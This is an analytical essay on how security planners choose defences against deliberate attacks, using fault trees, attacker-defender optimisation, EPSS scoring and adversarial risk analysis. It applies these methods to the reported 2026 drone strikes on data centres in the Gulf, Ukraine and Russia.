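But a planner cannot use the power law to predict how large an attack to expect at one site. It describes deaths from attacks worldwide, and an attack on a refinery with 40 workers cannot kill 400 workers. The number of attackers or the weight of a bomb may also follow a different pattern. The cause of the power law is uncertain. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two proposed explanations. In one, governments stop more of the large plots than the small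 ones. In the other, the sizes of attacks reflect the sizes of terrorist cells, which merge and break up over time. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) draws a comparison with earthquakes, where scientists can use small events to study large ones because the same physical process produces both. There is no agreed process for terrorism, so extending the power law beyond the largest known attack is riskier.

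### Software flaws and secret operations

Recent attacks are most useful for predicting the next one when attackers strike often and defenders can watch them. Computer systems, for example, have far more software flaws than defenders can fix at once, but criminals use only a small share of them.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists the evidence EPSS uses, including published attack code and signs of exploitation from sensors and honeypots (decoy systems set up for attackers to find). The scores change daily, so a burst of attacks on one flaw soon raises its score.

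According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), these scores are much better for deciding what to fix first than scores based on severity alone. Researchers judge them by efficiency (the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit) and coverage (the share of exploited flaws that defenders had prioritised). Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 14 of them. If the company fixes the 100 with the highest scores and 10 of those are among the 14, its efficiency is 10 per cent and its coverage is 71 per cent. Fixing 100 at random would catch one or two of the 14.

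Software exploitation is easier to predict than a raid on a reactor because attackers can copy a working exploit with almost no effort and use it on thousands of machines with the same flaw. Forecasters also learn within a month whether they were right, so they can correct their models when attackers switch to other flaws.

Even so, an EPSS score covers only part of the risk. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate the damage an exploit would do or allow for a site's own defences. A flaw that would let someone shut down the reactor's cooling may deserve attention before one that would only let them deface the visitor centre's website, even if the first scores 1 per cent and the second 50 per cent.

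EPSS is also little help against a foreign intelligence service that has found a flaw nobody else knows about and is saving it for one important target. The flaw has no score until someone discloses it, and the service may use it only once. Attacks on data centres, including those of 2026, are far too few to support a model like EPSS.

Secrecy also distorts the record of state operations. An intelligence service might carry out ten thefts, eight by recruiting an employee and two by breaking into a network. If victims discovered both break-ins but only one of the insiders, two-thirds of the known cases would be break-ins, although the service used insiders four times as often. Collecting more cases would not correct this error, because victims would keep missing most of the insiders. A planner who relied on the known cases would spend most on network security and too little on checking staff.

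## Models that search for the most damaging attack

When few attacks are on record, planners can learn more from the facility itself. Engineers know how a power station works and can calculate what would happen if someone broke a particular pump, even if nobody has ever tried. Planners can therefore look for the most damaging attacks first, then ask who could carry them out.

### Working back from the loss

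Engineers at nuclear plants use a method called vital area identification. They start with an unacceptable outcome, such as a large release of radiation, and work backwards to the smallest sets of equipment whose loss would cause it. To do this they draw a fault tree, the same kind of diagram Fischhoff and colleagues used for a car that would not start.

Suppose a plant has four components, A, B, C and D, and the unacceptable outcome occurs if both components in any of the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} or {C, D} fail. Engineers call these pairs minimal cut sets, because an attacker who breaks only one component of a pair does not cause the outcome.

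Planners need to keep at least one member of every pair working. They could do this by protecting A and C, A and D, or B and C. The engineers then note where each component is. If A and D share a room, that room is a vital area, and guarding it is enough because every pair includes A or D.

Reliability engineers use the same sets but judge them by how likely the parts are to fail together. If A and B each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but a saboteur can break both in an afternoon. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, warn that a system that looks robust against random failures may not survive an attacker who picks the right combination. Security planners therefore keep the fault tree's logic but ignore the failure probabilities.

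This method does not use past attacks, and guarding a room makes it harder to attack with either a hammer or a bomb. But the engineers can find only the combinations that their tree contains, and even experienced mechanics failed to notice most of what was missing from theirs. The method also suits a reactor better than a power grid, because a reactor either releases a dangerous amount of radiation or does not, while a grid can lose a tenth of its supply or half of it.

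### The worst attack on a power grid

Brown and colleagues, who work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, deal with partial losses by modelling three decisions in a row. A defender chooses which components to protect within a budget. An attacker sees the defences and destroys whichever components will cost the defender most. The operator then runs what is left as cheaply as possible, for instance by sending power along other lines. The cost includes a penalty for customers who go without. In symbols, the defender solves

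min over w of [ max over x of ( min over y of cost ) ]

where w is the set of defences, x the attack and y the way the operator runs the damaged system.

A computer can solve this by building up a list of attacks. It starts with one defence, finds the most damaging attack against it and adds that attack to the list. It then finds the defence that does best against all the listed attacks, and repeats the process. The search ends when the worst new attack does no more damage than an attack already on the list would do against the same defence.

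Brown and colleagues tried the model on a standard test grid with 69 power lines. They assumed that attackers could cut four lines at once, that planners could make eight lines invulnerable, and that each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000. The attackers could choose their four lines in about 865,000 ways and the planners could choose their eight in about 8.4 billion, so nobody could compare the plans by hand.

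| Lines protected | Cost of the worst attack that remains, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack on the undefended grid, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

On this grid, completely blocking the worst attack and then spending the rest of the budget as well as possible left a loss almost 28 per cent higher than the best plan did. Many planners would take that approach, so they can evidently focus too much on a calculated attack as well as on a recent one. The best plan protected only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker then ignored the other two, presumably because cutting them did much harm only if the protected lines were cut too.

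The result also counts against ranking components by importance and protecting them from the top down, because the best defence on a larger budget may have nothing in common with the best one on a smaller budget. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that puts its only bomb-disposal truck in the centre. If it could afford two, it would put them in two other places, neither central.

In 2006 the team could find the worst attack on a full-sized grid, but could solve the whole three-step problem only for modest-sized grids. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) extended the approach to measure how well a system keeps working through any set of disruptions.

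These models assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, since the defender can do no worse if the real attacker knows less. They also had military officers play the attackers using only public sources, which often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. But planners who assume that attackers see everything will undervalue secrecy. In the team's model of a border patrol, visible patrols and sensors gave an 11 per cent chance of detecting an intruder. Adding hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks on the route the intruder would otherwise have preferred raised the chance to 60 per cent, at least until intruders learned of them.

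### Three attacks and one defence

A smaller example illustrates the choice between planning by likelihood and planning for the worst case. Attack X would cause a loss of $40 million, Y $100 million and Z $60 million. A planner can afford to protect against only one of them. Protection would cut the loss from that attack by 90 per cent. X has just happened at another facility, so the planner thinks the next attack has a 0.7 probability of being X, 0.1 of being Y and 0.2 of being Z.

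If the planner protects X, the expected loss from an attack is

0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 24.8

The sums for the other choices work the same way. An adaptive attacker, who sees the defences and picks whatever still does the most damage, produces quite different results:

| Protected attack | Expected loss using the planner's probabilities ($ million) | Loss from an adaptive attacker ($ million) |
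|---|---|---|
| X | 24.8 | 100 (chooses Y) |
| Y | 41.0 | 60 (chooses Z) |
| Z | 39.2 | 100 (chooses Y) |

Protecting X looks best on the planner's probabilities and protecting Y is best against an adaptive attacker. Let q be the chance that the attacker is adaptive. The two choices are equally good when

24.8 × (1 − q) + 100q = 41 × (1 − q) + 60q

which gives q = 16.2 / 56.2, or about 0.29. Above 29 per cent the planner should protect Y, even though X is by far the likeliest attack from anyone who ignores the defences.

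The recent attack is the only reason to protect X. If the planner had thought all three equally likely, the expected loss would be 36.7 with Y protected and 54.7 with X protected, so Y would be the better choice whether or not the attacker adapts. If the recent attack had persuaded the planner to put only 0.5 on X, with the rest divided between Y and Z as before, the threshold would drop from 29 per cent to 7 per cent. Overreacting to the recent attack therefore biases the planner towards protecting X and also makes the planner demand much stronger evidence that attackers adapt.

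Hijackers and embassy attackers sometimes switched methods when defences improved, but those records do not give the chance of a switch at any one facility. The planner only needs to judge whether that chance is well above or well below 29 per cent.

### The quarrel over attack probabilities

A planner who multiplies the probability of each attack by its loss is using a version of the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula can be a poor guide to where to spend money, partly because its factors may rise and fall together.

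A warehouse might be nearly defenceless on half of all nights, when an attack would succeed nine times in ten, and well defended on the rest, when an attack would succeed one time in ten. Attackers who know the rota try on 20 per cent of the weak nights and never on the strong ones. A planner who multiplies the average chance of an attack by the average chance of success gets 0.1 × 0.5, or a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack per night. The true figure is 9 per cent, because attacks happen only on weak nights. If a second warehouse has a steady 12 per cent chance of attack and a 50 per cent chance of success, its figure is 6 per cent, so the planner would wrongly protect it first.

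The formula still works in this example if the planner enters a vulnerability of 0.9 rather than 0.5, because attackers come only on weak nights. But a planner needs to know how the attackers choose their night to enter the right number.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a national assessment of bioterrorism risk using event trees, diagrams that follow an attack from the choice of weapon and target through to its effects, with a probability at each branch. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also recommended that the department model what attackers were trying to achieve and calculate the probabilities from that, instead of asking intelligence analysts for them.

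The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it free to reject some. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, then defended the use of expert probabilities. They accept that terrorists adapt, but argue that analysts can estimate probabilities for current defences and update them when the defences change. They add that the defender rarely knows whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so officials should see the old and new estimates side by side. Analysts may struggle to give the absolute chance of an attack, but they can often say which of two attacks is more likely by comparing how difficult they are.

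They also argue that officials will rely on analysts' judgements even if nobody writes them as numbers, and that putting them in words is worse. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had in mind odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

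Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that numbers do not help if the attacker knows something the analyst does not. In one of their examples, analysts have records of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
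| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The analysts see only the top row and advise the defender to protect against A. The attackers know who carried out each attack, so they can see that B is about twice as easy for either kind of member. A looked easier only because the elite members nearly always chose it. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, their success rate will roughly double.

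In another example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from both plans to 200,000 each. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will switch to A if it would not, defending against both plans saves an expected 576,000 lives. Defending only against B, which looks like the obvious choice, saves 540,000.

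Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for cases like this. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit what is known and picks the defence whose worst expected loss across the list is smallest. With the numbers in their example, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
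| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending against both is the robust choice because it never results in more than 144,000 deaths, although it results in an extra 60,000 if the attacker knows nothing useful. The method still requires judgement about attackers, since someone has to decide which rows belong in the table, but that judgement covers a range of possibilities instead of a single guess.

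Ezell objected that invented examples do not show that these methods would work on a real national assessment, and that analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that nobody can consider knowledge they lack. They also cited an official evaluation of a crisis-warning system built for the US military. The system's makers found that simple models could nearly reach the target of 80 per cent accuracy by relying largely on whether there had been a recent conflict. These models missed every new outbreak, which was what users most needed to know about. A planner who expects the next attack to resemble the last could have an equally good record for years.

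Brown and Cox's examples prove that the formula can rank the wrong attack first, but do not show how often this happens in practice. They also claim that expert probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasting tournament in which a short course on probability made volunteers measurably more accurate. Ezell's side has not shown that the probabilities improve security decisions either. The National Research Council's 2010 committee took a middle position, keeping the three factors only as a framework. In *The Path Forward*, a chapter of its review, the committee also urged the department to build up its expertise in social science.

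### Simulating the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis tries to use probabilities while treating attacks as deliberate choices rather than chance events. The planner works through the decision from the attacker's point of view and assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain about the attacker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the uncertainty into three kinds. An attack may or may not succeed, even if the planner knows what both sides will do. The planner may not know the attacker's goals, beliefs or resources. The planner also may not know how the attacker makes decisions, for example by careful calculation or by habit.

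*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) sets out steps for choosing a defence against an attacker who can see the defences. The planner picks a possible defence, and a computer then draws an attacker at random, with particular aims and beliefs, and finds the attack this attacker would prefer. After many draws, the planner uses the share of attackers who choose each attack as its probability and calculates the expected loss. The planner repeats this for every other defence and compares the results.

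Suppose the planner facing X, Y and Z draws 1,000 attackers. Of these, 400 copy the recent attack regardless of the defences. Another 300 see the defences, can carry out any of the three attacks and want to do as much damage as possible. A further 200 want the same but lack the skill for Y. The last 100 can carry out Y, and choose it because they do not know whether it is protected.

| Protected attack | Choose X | Choose Y | Choose Z | Expected loss ($ million) |
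|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 400 | 200 | 53.6 |
| Y | 400 | 100 | 500 | 47.0 |
| Z | 600 | 400 | 0 | 64.0 |

Protecting Y is best, by a fairly small margin. The same attackers choose Y four times as often when it is unprotected as when it is protected, so no single probability for Y would have been right. Letting the probabilities depend on what the planner builds is the main advantage over the planner's original fixed values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

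The planner can also vary how well informed the attackers are. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (Gutfraind, 2010) does this with a single number, λ. It makes the probability of each plan proportional to e^(−λ × cost), where cost is the plan's cost to the attackers minus what they gain from it. If λ is zero, they choose at random. When λ is large, they almost always choose the plan with the lowest cost.

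Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate their method with a document-management company that has 60 employees and 90 computers. They treat fires and ordinary computer viruses as chance events, because neither responds to the company's defences. A competitor who might flood its website with traffic can respond to them, so they simulate the competitor's decision. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, adapt the approach to insiders, who usually know what defences an organisation has. They point out that strict measures can make employees feel distrusted, and that resentful employees may get around the rules. A planner who ignored this could pay for a defence that makes an insider attack more likely to succeed.

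The method's weakness is that it relies on a lot of guesswork. Nobody has a survey of attackers, so the 1,000 above are invented. If 500 of them were imitators instead of 400, and the other groups were reduced in proportion, protecting X would become slightly better than protecting Y. Banks and colleagues admit that every version of the method takes significant effort. The number of guesses grows quickly if the planner also models what the attacker thinks the planner will do. They note that people rarely reason more than two steps into each other's thinking outside highly structured games like chess, so planners can stop there.

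### The case against planning for the worst

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, think governments spend far too much on terrorism because they rarely ask whether a defence is worth its price. In a paper for the Cato Institute, they call for the tests that regulators apply to other hazards, including the cost of each life saved and whether the risk is already low enough to accept. Bruce Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes a comparison of this kind, in which deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the level at which regulators begin to consider a hazard unacceptable. The risk at the time was therefore about 1 in 3.5 million.

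Attacker-defender models do not answer this objection, because they assume that an attack will happen. They can identify the best way to spend a budget even if the whole budget is a waste. Suppose protection against any one of X, Y and Z costs $5 million a year. Protecting against Y reduces the loss from Y by $90 million, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of Y is above 5/90, or about 1 in 18. If the attacker can switch to another attack, the same protection reduces the loss by only $40 million, from $100 million to $60 million, so the yearly chance of an attack must exceed 1 in 8. Easier switching strengthens the case for protecting against Y rather than X, but weakens the case for buying either protection.

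Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, make this problem central. They call a system defensible if a modest investment greatly reduces the damage, and measure this as

D = (V with defence − V without defence) / U

where V is the value left after an attack and U is the system's full value. Ten identical depots worth $10 million each have a U of $100 million. If an adaptive attacker can destroy one, protecting nine of them achieves nothing, because the attacker goes to the tenth, and D is zero. Against an attacker who picks a depot at random, protecting nine gives a D of 0.09. Bier and Gutfraind conclude that finding the most damaging attack is not always a helpful guide to what to strengthen. When defensibility is low, they suggest looking at deterrence or emergency response instead.

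Protecting eight of the test grid's 69 lines more than halved the worst loss. But Bier and Gutfraind report earlier work in which hardening a significant share of an electricity system did not dramatically reduce the damage from an intelligent attack. Planners would have to run the calculation for their own system to know which result applies.

Schneier's best-known objection is to planning for "movie-plot threats", his term for detailed, frightening attacks that people prepare for because they make a good story. He argues that because terrorists have countless plots to choose from, money spent on blocking one is usually wasted unless the defender happens to guess right. He would rather spend it on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help against plots that nobody has imagined. His objection has some support from the experiments in which naming a danger made it seem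 more likely.

His objection applies more to scenario writing than to vital area identification, which does not involve imagining a plot. If engineers find that a plant depends on one room, that knowledge is useful against every attacker who might go there. Planners at a single site also have fewer targets to consider than a government protecting every stadium and railway station in a country, so they are more likely to defend the right one.

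A low death toll from terrorism does not show whether a particular facility needs guards, because the risk to an average citizen can be tiny while the risk to a particular reactor is large enough to justify them. Averages from past attacks are also unreliable when a few attacks cause much of the harm, as the power law for terrorist attacks implies. Mueller and Stewart's tests can account for this if planners include rare, very large losses and test a wide range of probabilities. Cost–benefit analysis then limits worst-case planning but still allows it.

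Real attackers may be less capable than the models assume. In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller complains that a major Department of Homeland Security report in 2009 spent only four paragraphs on what terrorists are like and described them as "relentless, patient, opportunistic, and flexible". Banks and colleagues similarly think that defences chosen using game theory tend to be expensive because the method assumes opponents who are more ruthless and calculating than most people are. Al Qaeda's planners did not behave like the attacker in the grid model when they dropped a nuclear target because of a false belief about airspace.

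Brown and colleagues are partly right that the defender can do no worse if the attacker is less capable, because protecting Y guarantees that the loss will not exceed $60 million. But if the attackers do not adapt and instead follow the planner's probabilities, protecting Y gives an expected loss of $41 million, while protecting X would have reduced it to $24.8 million. The $16.2 million difference is the price of insurance against an adaptive attacker. That insurance is worth buying more often at a reactor than at a warehouse, because the loss it prevents could be much larger.

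### Where the models draw the line around "plausible"

Someone still has to decide which attacks are possible, but that decision comes at a different point in each of the three methods. In vital area identification, engineers first include every combination of failures that would cause the outcome, however hard to bring about. Planners then compare each combination with what the attackers in the design basis threat could do. If those attackers can reach only two rooms before the guards arrive, planners exclude a set of equipment spread over five rooms.

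An attacker-defender model limits the attacks it considers by giving the attacker a budget. Brown and colleagues question whether terrorists could strike more than ten substations in one region at the same time, and suggest that a limit of ten might be suitably cautious. The model treats every attack within the budget as possible, whether or not anyone has a reason to make it, and excludes anything larger. Planners can rely less on a single cutoff by running the model with several budgets. A defence that works well against four, six and eight simultaneous attacks is safer than one that works perfectly against four but fails against five.

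Adversarial risk analysis accounts for attackers' motives as well as their means, and it assigns unlikely attacks a small probability instead of excluding them. But the simulated attackers can choose only from the planner's list of attacks, so the analysis leaves out any attack that nobody thought of.

The line can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If Y is beyond any attacker's means, an adaptive attacker will cause a loss of $60 million when the planner protects X and $40 million when the planner protects Z, so Z becomes the best choice. Suppose the planner is sure that the attacker will adapt but unsure whether Y is feasible, and puts the chance at r. Protecting Y leaves a loss of $60 million either way. Protecting Z leaves an expected loss of

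100r + 40 × (1 − r) = 40 + 60r

Protecting Y is therefore better if r is more than one-third. Months of analysis that raise the estimate of r from 50 to 80 per cent would not change the decision, but a day of engineering work would reverse it if it showed that Y needs equipment no plausible attacker could get.

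## The 2026 attacks on data centres

Planners can learn whether an attack is feasible from engineering work or from an attack on someone else's site. In 2026 the armed forces of Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres with drones. Most of these sites ran ordinary cloud or telecoms services, but at least two also trained AI models. Planners at AI compute sites elsewhere therefore have to decide how much the strikes should change the list of attacks they plan for.

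### The Gulf

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), AWS at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and fire. On 2 March it named drones as the cause and reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting.

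AWS divides each of its regions into zones, so that a fault in one should not stop the others. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two. By 3 March at least 25 AWS services were down and at least 34 were running poorly. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

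Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) describes a second disruption in Bahrain in late March. In April another zone failed, which took the whole region offline.

On 15 September AWS announced that some of its customers' data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) explains that AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one particular UAE zone. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them.

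AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its design could withstand. The Czech report *Cloud není připraven na válku* (volny.centrum.cz) points out that such zones protect against technical faults and natural disasters, but not necessarily against a coordinated strike on several sites.

### Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. A strike on Kyiv on 23 September cut off about 100,000 households from the internet, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. The next day Russia destroyed a data centre that housed the equipment of the web hosting company MiroHost.

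Backup sites made a large difference. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) compares two companies whose data centres Russia hit that week. Datagroup kept all its services running from other sites, but Cosmonova had to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

Ukraine began hitting Russian data centres in October. Three of them belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company:

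| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; the site stopped operating |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site stopped operating |
| 10–11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | The site stopped operating |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | No effect on the bank's services |
| 18 October | VK, near St Petersburg | VK reported no effect; outside monitors recorded disruption |

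VK runs Russia's largest social network. *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company's network connectivity fell to 56 per cent of normal and that users filed thousands of complaints, though it was not clear that the strike had caused them. Companies have a reason to play down damage, so their statements are more reliable when they admit a failure than when they say that something survived.

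The Yandex strikes show how quickly an attacker can use up a defender's spare capacity. After the first one, Yandex advised cloud customers to move to its other zones, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. Three days later, the company had lost all or part of three of its five large data centres. It now advised customers to use any other disaster recovery plan they had, according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026). UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports that more than 80 cloud services were affected, including the one that gives programmers access to YandexGPT, the company's AI model.

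Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. All three may be out of action, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, but Yandex has not disclosed their condition. The Vladimir machine had 1,088 Nvidia A100 chips, which Yandex cannot legally replace because of US export controls. It was small by current standards, since the world's fastest supercomputer is about 137 times faster, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reports that Yandex may need up to six months to rebuild its sites if nobody attacks them again.

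The campaign has continued into the winter. Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* reports a Russian strike on another Ukrainian data centre in November. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports one in Dnipro on 2 December. Both articles rely on Russia's defence ministry, and the extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown when CNews published its report.

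No report on these strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine or Russia describes anyone stealing model weights. The attackers interrupted services and destroyed equipment and data.

### Why armies chose data centres

All three attackers, or people reporting on them, gave military reasons. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Russia's defence ministry said Ukrainian data centres processed intelligence for the armed forces. Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico story summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

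These explanations may be partly excuses, but they matter to a planner because many commercial sites have military customers. Kahn writes that the US military runs some work on AWS and has used Anthropic's AI model Claude there for some intelligence tasks. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, told Politico that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and its destruction gives a definite military advantage. He thought storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could qualify. By that test, an AI developer that takes on defence work may make its data centre a lawful target in a war.

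Retaliation also played a part. After the Sasovo strike, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was answering Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and always responded "in mirror-like fashion". The strike came about two weeks after Russia began its heaviest strikes on Kyiv's data centres. There is much less reason to think that Russia copied Iran, since their campaigns were six months apart. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia was instead looking for other ways to win after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

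Ukraine attacked warehouses before it attacked data centres. According to Mediasat, drones began hitting the depots of Wildberries, a Russian online marketplace, in mid-summer, then those of its competitor Ozon, and reached Yandex in early October. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia, says in PBS's *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale* that the Wildberries warehouses were "not especially secured" because they were not military or high-value political targets. Much the same was true of data centres. It isn't clear whether Ukraine chose these targets because others were better defended, which would be substitution, or because it had enough drones to widen its campaign.

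A site can also be at risk because of its neighbours. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that the Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry. At first, nobody outside Ukraine's armed forces could tell which of the two was the drones' intended target.

### Who had warned of such attacks

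Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at the Ukrainian government's data centre early in its invasion. Kahn reports that the March strikes were nonetheless believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. Many people seem to have forgotten the earlier attack or never noticed it, but a planner who kept a register of attacks would have had at least one precedent.

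Data centres suffered few reported attacks in peacetime. Mission Critical Magazine's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts five reported cases of physical sabotage or theft of equipment at data centres between 2006 and 2016. In 2021 an American court sentenced a Texan to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He had tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that in 2026 somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre. Although it targeted a person, the shooting suggests that some opponents of data centres are willing to use violence.

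Because there were so few cases, people who warned of physical attacks before March 2026 mostly reasoned from how exposed data centres were and how much depended on them. In IT Brew's *Former CISA chief of staff warns that data centers face physical threats* (2025), Kiersten Todt, formerly of the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued that a physical breach could lead to stolen information, financial losses and interrupted operations. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, went further, describing data centres as "perilously exposed" and urging the United States to treat them as national defence assets because the economy and the armed forces relied on them.

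Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, had reached a similar view by looking for choke points. He co-wrote a study of infrastructure that the whole world depends on, including data centres and undersea cables. He told Kahn that he had spoken to many senior officials for the study and found that "basically no one" was thinking about these risks systematically.

Some AI security specialists were focused on a different danger, cyberattacks that could extract a model's weights. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed this danger and criticised people for treating AI data centres like any other data centre. It listed physical access as one of six layers of security.

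FPRI and Kallenborn correctly identified the kind of target by asking what would do the most harm if destroyed, which is roughly how engineers at a nuclear plant look for vital areas. But operators need more than a warning that data centres are exposed to decide what to build. According to Kahn, most sites already had high fences, cameras and controlled entrances, which are meant to protect against intruders on the ground.

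### Changes after the strikes

In 2025 the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would cover 26 square kilometres and use 5 gigawatts of power. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is under construction. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map that they claimed showed its location.

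Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that officials now expect to spread the project's later phases across the country. They are considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design includes drone and missile interceptors, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and could not establish how much the changes would cost or how close officials were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned.

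Potential tenants may be hesitating too. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, which Emirati and US officials had presented as the campus's first tenant, had still not signed a lease. The strikes could have caused the delay, but leases of that size can stall for many other reasons.

Owners and customers are also arguing over who should bear the losses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* mentions the rising cost of insuring data centres in the Middle East. AWS stopped billing customers in the affected regions and gave them $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to volny.centrum.cz. Yandex, by contrast, added a clause to its user agreement that frees it from liability for drone attacks, though it says many of its services already had such terms.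 American insurers similarly pulled back from insuring terrorism risk after September 2001.

Russia's government acted earlier than Ukraine's. In August, before any confirmed major strike on a Russian data centre, President Putin gave the state power to take over critical infrastructure that its owners had protected poorly against drones. This did not prevent an attack on Yandex two months later. Ukraine decided in late September to better protect its data centres, and is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. Its prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that planners should prepare for the worst case.

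Koretskyi had good reason to say so, because several data centres in Ukraine had already been hit in one week. Anatolii Frolenkov, who works for an internet exchange, told the Kyiv Independent that providers can limit the damage by duplicating equipment and spreading it over several places, including other countries. But even in Ukraine, many providers cannot afford to prepare for the worst case in this way.

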